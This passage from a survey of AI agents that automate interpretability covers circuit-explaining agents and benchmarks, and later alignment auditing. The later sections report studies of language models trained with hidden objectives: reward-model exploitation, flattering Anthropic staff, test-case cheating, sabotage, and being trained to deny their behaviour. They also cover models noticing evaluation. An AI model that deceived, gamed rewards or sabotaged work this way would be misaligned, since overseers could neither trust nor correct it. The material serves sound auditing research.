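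Later methods mostly try to improve the estimates. One common change, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises, is to average the slope over several points between the two activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, and proposed a score that shows which estimates to distrust:

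R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

The vector δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives of L. If R is close to 0, the estimate is probably sound. If R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the researcher can calculate a correction for that component only, which takes more computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests another new method for this step on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating circuits.

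### Describing the parts with a fixed procedure

All these algorithms return a list of components and connections, which researchers still have to explain. Conmy and his colleagues described automating this step as an exciting direction for future work.

The lists get long when the components are features. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows the features that influenced the answer to one prompt and how strongly they influenced each other. To make the graph readable, they manually group features with similar roles. This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

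Patel and his colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group the features, at about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. It first describes each feature from five exemplars and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. They tried this on 100 questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model under study has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The procedure found a group for the middle step for 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, so these features affected the result. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about.

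*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the describing model better evidence. For the prompts being studied, it calculates which input tokens drive each feature and which output tokens the feature promotes. It then groups features that are similar in both respects and has language models describe the groups. On the capitals task, its descriptions predicted the input side about as well as human ones did (a mean correlation of 0.77, against 0.78) and the output side better (0.81, against 0.65). The comparison favored ADAG because it writes several descriptions of each group and keeps the one with the highest score.

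When a label turns out too coarse, neither procedure runs another experiment to refine it.

### An agent with four tools

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues introduced an agent for the step after localisation, which is to describe what each component of a circuit does. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and receives one component along with 20 prompts for the task. Its four tools are attention patterns, the logit lens (applied to the component's own output), activation patching, and a numbered list of a prompt's tokens, which lets the agent apply the other tools at the right positions.

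The agent starts with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require it to use patching. The agent stops when it returns a final hypothesis instead of another request. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

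This agent can't write its own analysis code, so it has freedom mainly in the prompts it invents. In one published run, it studied head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. In the initial results, the head attended to the recipient with a weight of more than 0.8 and promoted that name. The agent considered whether the head responds to giving in particular, to whoever is not acting, or just to names early in the sentence. To find out, it wrote sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), with the names in reverse order, and with three people instead of two.

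It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, but only if that person has a human name. The head did not behave this way with companies or celestial bodies. The original study could not have found this limit because its templates were all about people.

The agent's account also contains a mistake that its tools made likely. Wang and colleagues found by path patching that the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from the wrong name. The agent, which has no tool for path patching, attributed the selection to head 9.9 itself. It also remarked that the specialisation makes "evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

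Once every component has a description, Claude Opus 4.1 sorts the descriptions into clusters with a shared function. It does this separately for each token position and without running further experiments.

### A tie with the one-shot baseline

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
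| Name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The top row has 18 heads instead of the original 26 because it leaves out the eight backup heads. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published roles for that circuit.

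In the one-shot baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote its description in a single pass from the results of the same interpretability tools on ten prompts, with the prompts for patching chosen at random. The agent ran more experiments but did only about as well as the baseline, and neither system consistently matched the human experts.

One likely reason is that the judge only had to choose among two to seven broad roles. In the circuit for years, the eight heads pass on the starting year and the four MLP layers favour later ones, so even a vague description could be matched to the right role. The results that both systems saw at the start may often have been enough for a correct match. For example, they already showed that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name. The agent later learned details such as the head's limit to human names, but the published description did not include them, so they could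 not raise its score. Claude had also memorised at least one of the six circuits, which may have helped both systems.

The tie therefore suggests that choosing experiments adds little when the task is to assign a component to a broad role. It is much weaker evidence about precise descriptions, because checking those requires a more exact reference answer.

### Circuits with known roles

In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues introduced the benchmark AgenticInterpBench in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* It contains 84 small transformers with 163 circuit components, and each component's role comes from a computer program.

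The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. A compiler can turn a RASP program directly into a transformer, but the resulting weights look unnatural. An earlier collection called InterpBench therefore trained new transformers to use the same circuits. During training, swapping a component's activation between two inputs had to have the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program, and components outside the circuit incurred a penalty if they contributed. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its variable, wrote a short description of its role, and gave it one of five tags:

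| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The circuits are much simpler than most in real language models. They have about two components on average, and none has more than ten.

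### How HYVE works

HYVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) is the agent that Khan and colleagues built for this benchmark. It receives the circuit's location and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes Python code to measure it, and summarises the results. It may not intervene on the model yet.
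2. **Hypothesise.** It makes one testable claim about what the component computes, from which positions, and what it passes on.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, writes down the result that the hypothesis predicts, and runs the code. It then has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis, and its instructions tell it to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. A refuted claim goes back to step 2, along with the reason it failed.
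4. **Classify.** After it has studied all the components, it sees the five tags for the first time and assigns one to each component, with a one-sentence description.
5. **Summarise.** It explains how information flows through the circuit and what task the whole model performs.

Steps 1 and 3 allow up to five attempts at running code, and each component gets at most three hypotheses. If none passes, HYVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. The agent can use ready-made functions for common tests or write its own. This lets it run tests that Haklay and colleagues' agent could not, but its code can also fail in more ways.

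### A worked example: the fraction of x's

One of the 84 models reads a sequence of letters and returns, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c x a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3:

output at position t = (number of x's in the first t letters) / t

The program marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the trained model, the MLP in layer 0 does the marking, which makes it an indicator. Head 2 in layer 1 does the averaging, which makes it an aggregator. A head can compute an average over t positions by giving each one a weight of 1/t.

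HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded the MLP layer's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while those for any two other letters were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. The agent hypothesized that the layer detects "x" and tested this by replacing the layer's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and then doing the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, the model should treat the letter as if it had changed. The effects were 0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete change, so the agent accepted the hypothesis and later chose the correct tag.

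The averaging head is harder. One description from HYVE correctly identified it as computing the running fraction, but added that it attends preferentially to the x's. In fact it attends equally to all the letters so far, and the difference matters. If the head gave each "x" twice the weight of another letter, its output after "c x a" would be

(2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/2

instead of 1/3. Human and model judges were told to count such descriptions as partly correct.

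HYVE's validation plan for this head could miss an error like that. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the damage varied with the fraction of x's. This tests whether the head is needed for the fraction, but a head that attended more to x's could also pass. Comparing the head's attention weights on "x" and on other letters would have distinguished the two explanations.

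### Results by model

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four models. Two judge models scored the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower score counted. People rated the hypotheses and validation plans for 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
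| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Hypothesis follows from the observation (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Cost of the whole benchmark | $77 | $148 | $34 | Self-hosted |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags. Tagging every head as an aggregator and every MLP layer as a mapper would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Choosing this rule requires the tag frequencies, which HYVE didn't have, but Qwen's 67% is still hardly better.

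Task accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the agent understood the circuit. HYVE sees five examples of the task and is instructed to trust them over the mechanism it has found if the two conflict. A capable model can often work out from "c x a" and a few similar examples that the output is a running fraction. The component descriptions are the best test of the explanation itself, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

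### Where the loop breaks

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from what they had observed, but they had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 wrote the best validation plans, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans were more likely to test only part of the hypothesis. Gemini was in between on both. It had the best scores for task and component descriptions, though it was only just ahead of Claude on component descriptions.

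Most failures were ordinary programming errors. The agents got array dimensions wrong, misused library functions, miscounted positions because of the marker that opens each sequence, or forgot to return results in the required form. The gap in plan quality is less certain than the gap in how often the code ran, because the two human raters agreed only moderately on which plans were sound.

If each of the five attempts failed independently 48% of the time, all five would fail in only 2.5% of cases. But GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did, which Khan and colleagues attribute to failed code. This suggests that the failures were not independent and that GPT-5.4 often didn't fix the underlying mistake after reading the error message.

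Newer models have replaced these and should make fewer programming errors. But more reliable code would not have helped with the averaging head, because even a perfectly executed ablation would not have ruled out the wrong explanation. Khan and colleagues suggest giving agents better ready-made functions and tighter limits on how they run code. These changes would also address only the programming errors.

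### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, which nobody had trained to follow a known program. Other researchers had located a circuit that the model uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Khan and colleagues selected ten components based on this work, ran their own interventions on 99 prompts to establish the components' roles, and had three people rate HYVE's descriptions.

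| HYVE running on | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Five of the components are heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Claude identified head 15.13 as the main carrier of B on its first attempt. It guessed that head 16.1 was the main carrier of C, because that head attends mostly to C, and predicted that removing it would lower the accuracy, but the accuracy did not fall. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other carriers of C, heads 15.3 and 15.31, are missing. When it removed all three, the accuracy fell much further than when it removed only the other two. In the researchers' own test, removing the backup as well lowered the accuracy from 41% to 12%.

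This kind of follow-up led Wang and colleagues to the Backup Name Movers, and a fixed list of single ablations would have missed it. HYVE's design helped because the agent could write code that removed several heads at once and could see its earlier findings about other components. The patching tool used by Haklay and colleagues' agent appears to report only each component's separate effect.

Gemini mostly failed for a different reason. It treated components whose output correlates with the answer as if they caused it. Khan and colleagues had included several components that look important under the logit lens but have little effect when removed. Their measurements for three MLP layers show how misleading the lens can be:

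| MLP layer | Answer among the lens's top five tokens | Accuracy with the layer's output set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 74% |
| 29 | 39% | 100% |
| 31 | 57% | 99% |

An agent that relied on the lens would choose layer 31 and ignore layer 20, the only one of the three that the model clearly needs. The model may already have computed the answer before the last few layers, so a layer's output there can point towards the answer without contributing much to it. Layer 31 also gives high scores to A, B, C and the sums of any two of them, so its signal isn't specific to the answer.

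Gemini had the highest score for component descriptions on the benchmark and by far the lowest here. With only ten components, the exact ranking doesn't mean much, but a gap of seven correct answers between Gemini and Claude is hard to attribute to chance. The benchmark circuits probably had fewer misleading signals of this kind, since they contain only components that contribute to the task.

### Prescribed steps or free choice?

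HYVE's order of work is fixed, so Khan and colleagues could remove steps to see what they contribute. The table gives the share of correct task descriptions:

| | Full HYVE | Without observation | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Both steps clearly helped Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4's losses from skipping them are no larger than its normal variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 4 points on a subset of 31 tasks. GPT-5.4 also benefited less from validation because so many of its validation attempts failed.

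General coding agents can already search for circuits when asked, as the speaker points out in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. Khan and colleagues also compared HYVE with one such agent, Claude Code. They gave it the same 31 tasks, information and underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), but no prescribed steps.

Claude Code described the tasks correctly as often as HYVE did (77%), but its tags and component descriptions were worse. It made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12 others, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. The outputs it was required to produce would not have shown that these interventions were missing.

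A prescribed workflow helps most when the agent has an easier way to reach a plausible answer, as it did here. The input-output examples often reveal the task, and a logit lens result can look like an explanation. An agent that is free to stop there often will, so it makes sense to require an intervention before it accepts a hypothesis. A workflow can also save money; DAFI used far fewer tokens than Claude Code.

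But requiring a test does not ensure that the test is a good one. The ablation planned for the averaging head met HYVE's requirement but couldn't detect the error. Gemini followed the same steps as Claude on the arithmetic circuit and got seven roles wrong. A stricter rule might require an intervention that distinguishes the hypothesis from its most plausible alternative.

HYVE fixes only the order of the steps and the kind of evidence required. Prescribing the experiments too would be a mistake, because nobody could have known in advance that head 16.1 had to be removed together with two others. But HYVE is still too rigid in that it never returns to a component after moving on. If it had studied head 16.1 before the two main carriers of C, there would have been less reason to suspect a backup.

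*Circuit Oracle* (2026) takes a looser approach, in which an agent answers questions about a model by exploring an attribution graph. Each kind of question has its own "skill", made up of written instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering features. The agent did at least as well as specialised methods that don't use the graph, on tasks such as detecting misleading features that a classifier relied on. A researcher can add a new kind of question by writing another skill, without retraining the agent.

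## Finding out how a whole model behaves

An agent that explains a component can measure that component's activation on any input. An agent that studies how a whole model behaves may have much less to measure. If it wants to know when a classifier fails, it has no component to examine, but it can use the probability that the classifier gives to the right class as a score. An agent looking for a hidden tendency in a language model doesn't have even a score, because it can't count instances of a behaviour before it knows what the behaviour is.

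Studying a whole model also means searching more inputs. A short sentence is often enough to activate a feature, but a behaviour may appear only with a certain kind of user, on a certain topic or after several turns of conversation. Fixed test sets tend to miss rare failures, and programs that optimise prompts tend to find strings that real users are unlikely to type. Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic therefore search over categories of ordinary questions instead of single prompts. The failures they found include a model enthusiastically recommending illegal goods in reply to an innocuous question.

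### Choosing neurons in a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues tried MAIA, their agent for vision models, on two questions about whole classifiers. The first was about a network trained to distinguish four dog breeds in synthetic pictures. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared on one type of background, so the network could use the background as a shortcut. Its accuracy was only 0.731 on a balanced test set that paired breeds and backgrounds differently.

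The network's final layer has 512 neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues first reduced these to 50 by training a classifier on their activations with a standard statistical penalty, which minimises

prediction error + λ Σ|w|

where each w is the weight on one neuron. The penalty pushes most weights to zero and leaves the most informative neurons. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and kept 22 that it judged to respond to one breed whatever the background. The researchers trained a new classifier on those 22 neurons, still using only the unbalanced pictures.

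| Neurons | Number | Used balanced pictures? | Accuracy on balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by the penalty | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

With the same data and number of neurons, the neurons MAIA chose did 8 percentage points better than those selected using the penalty. The penalty can't easily separate a dog neuron from a background neuron, because both predict the breed in the unbalanced pictures. MAIA could generate a picture of the same breed on a new background and check whether the neuron still responded.

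This doesn't show that MAIA can discover a shortcut, since the researchers already knew about the backgrounds and asked it to check for robustness. MAIA also still worked on one neuron at a time, so the task was closer to labelling than to an open search. Nearly half of the improvement over the original network came from the statistical step that cut 512 neurons to 50. A researcher who can collect a small balanced dataset does slightly better with the penalty alone, without 50 agent runs, so MAIA's advantage is for cases where nobody has such data.

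### Searching for biased classes

For the second, more open question, Rott Shaham and colleagues connected MAIA to the output of ResNet-152 for one ImageNet class at a time. They asked it to find settings in which the classifier gives images of that class a lower probability, or a subset of the class that the classifier scores clearly higher than the rest. MAIA wrote prompts, generated the images and compared the scores. It reported a bias for some classes but found that the classifier behaved uniformly for others, such as flagpoles.

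The researchers call this experiment exploratory and say it revealed only broad categories of failure. The experiment shows that MAIA's design carries over to questions about a whole model, but not how often the reported biases are real, because nobody knew the right answers. The images were synthetic, so a low score could also mean that the image generator drew an unconvincing example of the class.

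### Classifiers with a known dependence

To find out how often such an agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors that each depend on a known attribute, and tested their self-reflective agent SAIA on them. Each detector combines a program that scores how clearly an object is present with another that checks for the attribute. If d is the object's score, the detector returns

d, if the attribute is present
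(1 − α)d, if it is absent

With α = 0.9, a bird detector that depends on beaches gives a bird in a forest a tenth of its normal score. The 18 types of dependence include colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

SAIA again checks each answer on two new sets of images. Here both sets contain the object, but only one contains the attribute SAIA named, and everything else varies.

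SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' scores better with each round, and came to predict them almost as well as the true description did. But for detectors with α = 0.9, GPT-4 judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth than those of the three rival methods in only 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Many of the dependences were probably easy for every method to find. SAIA did worse on unusual ones, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model's priors about the world limit which hypotheses SAIA considers.

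SAIA also tested two widely used models without planted dependences. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists partly by traditional laboratories. A version of YOLOv8 trained to detect objects for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The YOLOv8 finding matters most, since a self-driving car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. SAIA's test images support the finding that crosswalks make detection more likely, but they don't measure how many pedestrians the model would miss on real roads.

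### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers can set a test with a known answer by training a behaviour into a language model and asking someone else to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found its hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how that objective works. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The target model had read invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 mistakes reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training then taught it to exploit 47 of these. To win, an auditor must discover that the model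 knows about the reward models' biases and is acting on them, rather than only notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents for this kind of work:

- **An investigator** chats with the target, uses interpretability tools and searches the training data. It solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs. When an outer agent ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, this rose to 42%.
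- **An evaluation agent** receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.
- **A red-teaming agent** holds hundreds of conversations at once and reports anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

The investigator's main weakness was that it settled on an early hypothesis and stayed with it. Starting several investigators from scratch is a simple remedy. If runs are independent, at least one of four will succeed with probability

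1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 43%

so the whole gain could come from extra attempts. The outer agent still had to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be too optimistic for a new target.

The evaluation agent had an easier task because it was given a behaviour to look for. Its ten test models also got their behaviours from written instructions rather than training, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. Even so, the agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and behaviours that are hard to provoke.

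### What the internal tools contributed

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the hidden-objective game. The interpretability tool was an SAE, which helped only when its own training data included the invented documents. In later work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that it worked mostly as a complicated way to search those documents.

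The researchers tested a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation h into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation ĥ, and training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². An agent can then read the description directly, without working out what a list of features means. The researchers trained this autoencoder and a new SAE on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

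With the new tool, agents could find the root cause even without access to the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any setup. It had features for individual symptoms, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to suggest chocolate, then read descriptions of the target's activations during that answer. The descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models.

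The descriptions need checking, though, because they often get the theme of a text right but invent details, such as a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur over several tokens. They also found that the tool didn't significantly increase the number of symptoms discovered, and that a version trained on a later layer missed the root cause.

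More information could also make the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the target's early training data did better than those that could search all of it. The revealing documents were in the early data, but agents that could search everything mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one secret can't show which ones work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only when triggered. One example of the second kind is giving only positive feedback when the user is a researcher at Anthropic.

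Sheshadri and colleagues taught models each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. Models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour in about half of their answers to probing questions, so the researchers trained all the models not to admit it, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training. After the stronger version, the models admitted it about 1% to 2% of the time. Combining the 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two versions gives 56 models.

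The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most setups it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Each setup gets 16 runs per target.

Several tools sample text in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message, and with text completion, it continues a plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent receives all the results.

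| Tool in addition to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did best on average by a wide margin, but their success depended heavily on how the target was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse.

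Internal tools followed the same pattern at a lower level. These were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for both kinds of model.

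Researchers have since used *AuditBench* to test newer tools. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a score of 59% for an add-on that gets a model to describe the behaviours it learned in training, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The comparison is fair because the same investigator agent used both, but the gain is small.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They put a tool's collected outputs into one prompt and asked the same small Claude model to guess the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test helped little or not at all when an agent had to decide how to use them. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

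The agent may hardly use the tool. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions solve this by taking most of the choice away from the agent, which explains why the same sampling methods went from useless to the best in the benchmark.

A noisy tool can also mislead the agent. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries still helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But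 it found concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent called this behavior sycophancy.

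The design of the internal tools may have added to the problem. The agent couldn't apply the SAE, the logit lens or the activation oracle to a conversation of its own. Each tool returned results for the same 50 general prompts, so the agent had no flexibility in how it used them. No internal tool exposed the target that flatters Anthropic researchers, probably because general prompts don't trigger that behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another, because the target itself invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. In the hidden-objective game, by contrast, the agents that read activation descriptions could choose where to look, and they looked at the answer that had just shown a symptom.

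Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent should at least use its tools, but it can't make up for a tool that never examines the relevant input.

### Questioning from outside or looking inside

For most questions about what a model does, it makes sense to start by testing how it responds to inputs. This gives direct evidence, works on models whose internals are unavailable, and found more on *AuditBench* than examining internals did. The results also suggest generating many varied inputs in bulk, because an agent that writes them one at a time tends to try too few.

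Outside tests can also explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and then edits the prompt to find the cause. It runs 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour and measures each over 30 responses. In one case, a model wrote faulty code for a random number function, apparently because the parameters had misleading names. The agent can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the error goes away.

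Karvonen and colleagues used the measured outcomes to test three tools that read a model's internals: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or from the transcript and a tool's output. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript, and the output almost never stated that one caused the other.

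The test somewhat favours outside methods, because it covers only effects that researchers can measure by running the model again, and most of the behaviours were simple. But it uses behaviour that arose naturally, which is an advantage over planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in auditing games carries over to natural behaviour. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, building internal tools that clearly help agents is an open challenge.

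Internal tools are more promising when an auditor doesn't know what to ask. One *AuditBench* target expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. In the easiest version of this target, plain chat exposed the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for SAE features about regulation and 14 for the activation oracle. Two of the scaffolded tools reached 15, so internal access wasn't essential. Internal tools may also help to connect several symptoms to one cause, as in the hidden-objective game.

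Descriptions of a model's activations are most useful for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of its activations at 50 points in each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

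If an internal tool suggests a cause, researchers should next test it with an experiment that changes the supposed cause in the prompt or the activations. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating a causal claim as suggestive if it rests only on the tool's output.

### When an audit finds nothing

How reassuring this is depends on how often the same audit would have found the problem. Let p be the probability of a hidden behaviour before the audit, and s the share of such behaviours that the audit detects. If it never accuses a normal model, then

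P(behaviour | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. With the best tool on the easiest kind of *AuditBench* target, s was 86.6%, so finding nothing would lower the probability to 1.5%. On the hardest kind, s averaged 22.2% across all tools, so finding nothing would lower the probability only to 8%. Nobody knows which kind a real model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model.

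*AuditBench* can't measure how often an agent reports a planted behaviour in a normal model, because all 56 targets have one and the agent always submits ten guesses, with no way to report that it found nothing. Some targets may also not show their behaviour clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 targets from the benchmark's smaller Qwen series. Only seven showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. An agent that misses a behaviour the target rarely shows hasn't necessarily audited it badly.

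Including normal models makes the test more realistic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three that had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, with scores and a summary report. Only one saboteur stood out in the report and average scores. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

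The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the summary left it out, and the averages obscured it among many milder faults that the benign models also had. A behaviour that appears in 1% of transcripts barely changes an average over thousands of them. So before anyone accepts that an audit found nothing, they should read its worst transcripts and check that the prompts covered the situations in which the model will work.

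## Checking whether an explanation is true

Agents sometimes produce explanations that sound right and are false. Researchers have four main ways to catch them:

| Check | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Descriptions that are false, too broad or too narrow | Whether the model uses the component for anything |
| Compare with a known answer | Errors of any size, down to one wrong detail | Problems that arise only in naturally trained models |
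| Compare with published human findings | Disagreements with experts about real models | Mistakes in the publication, lucky guesses and recall |
| Rerun the work | Missing experiments, faulty code and results that don't repeat | A badly chosen experiment that gives the same result every time |

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

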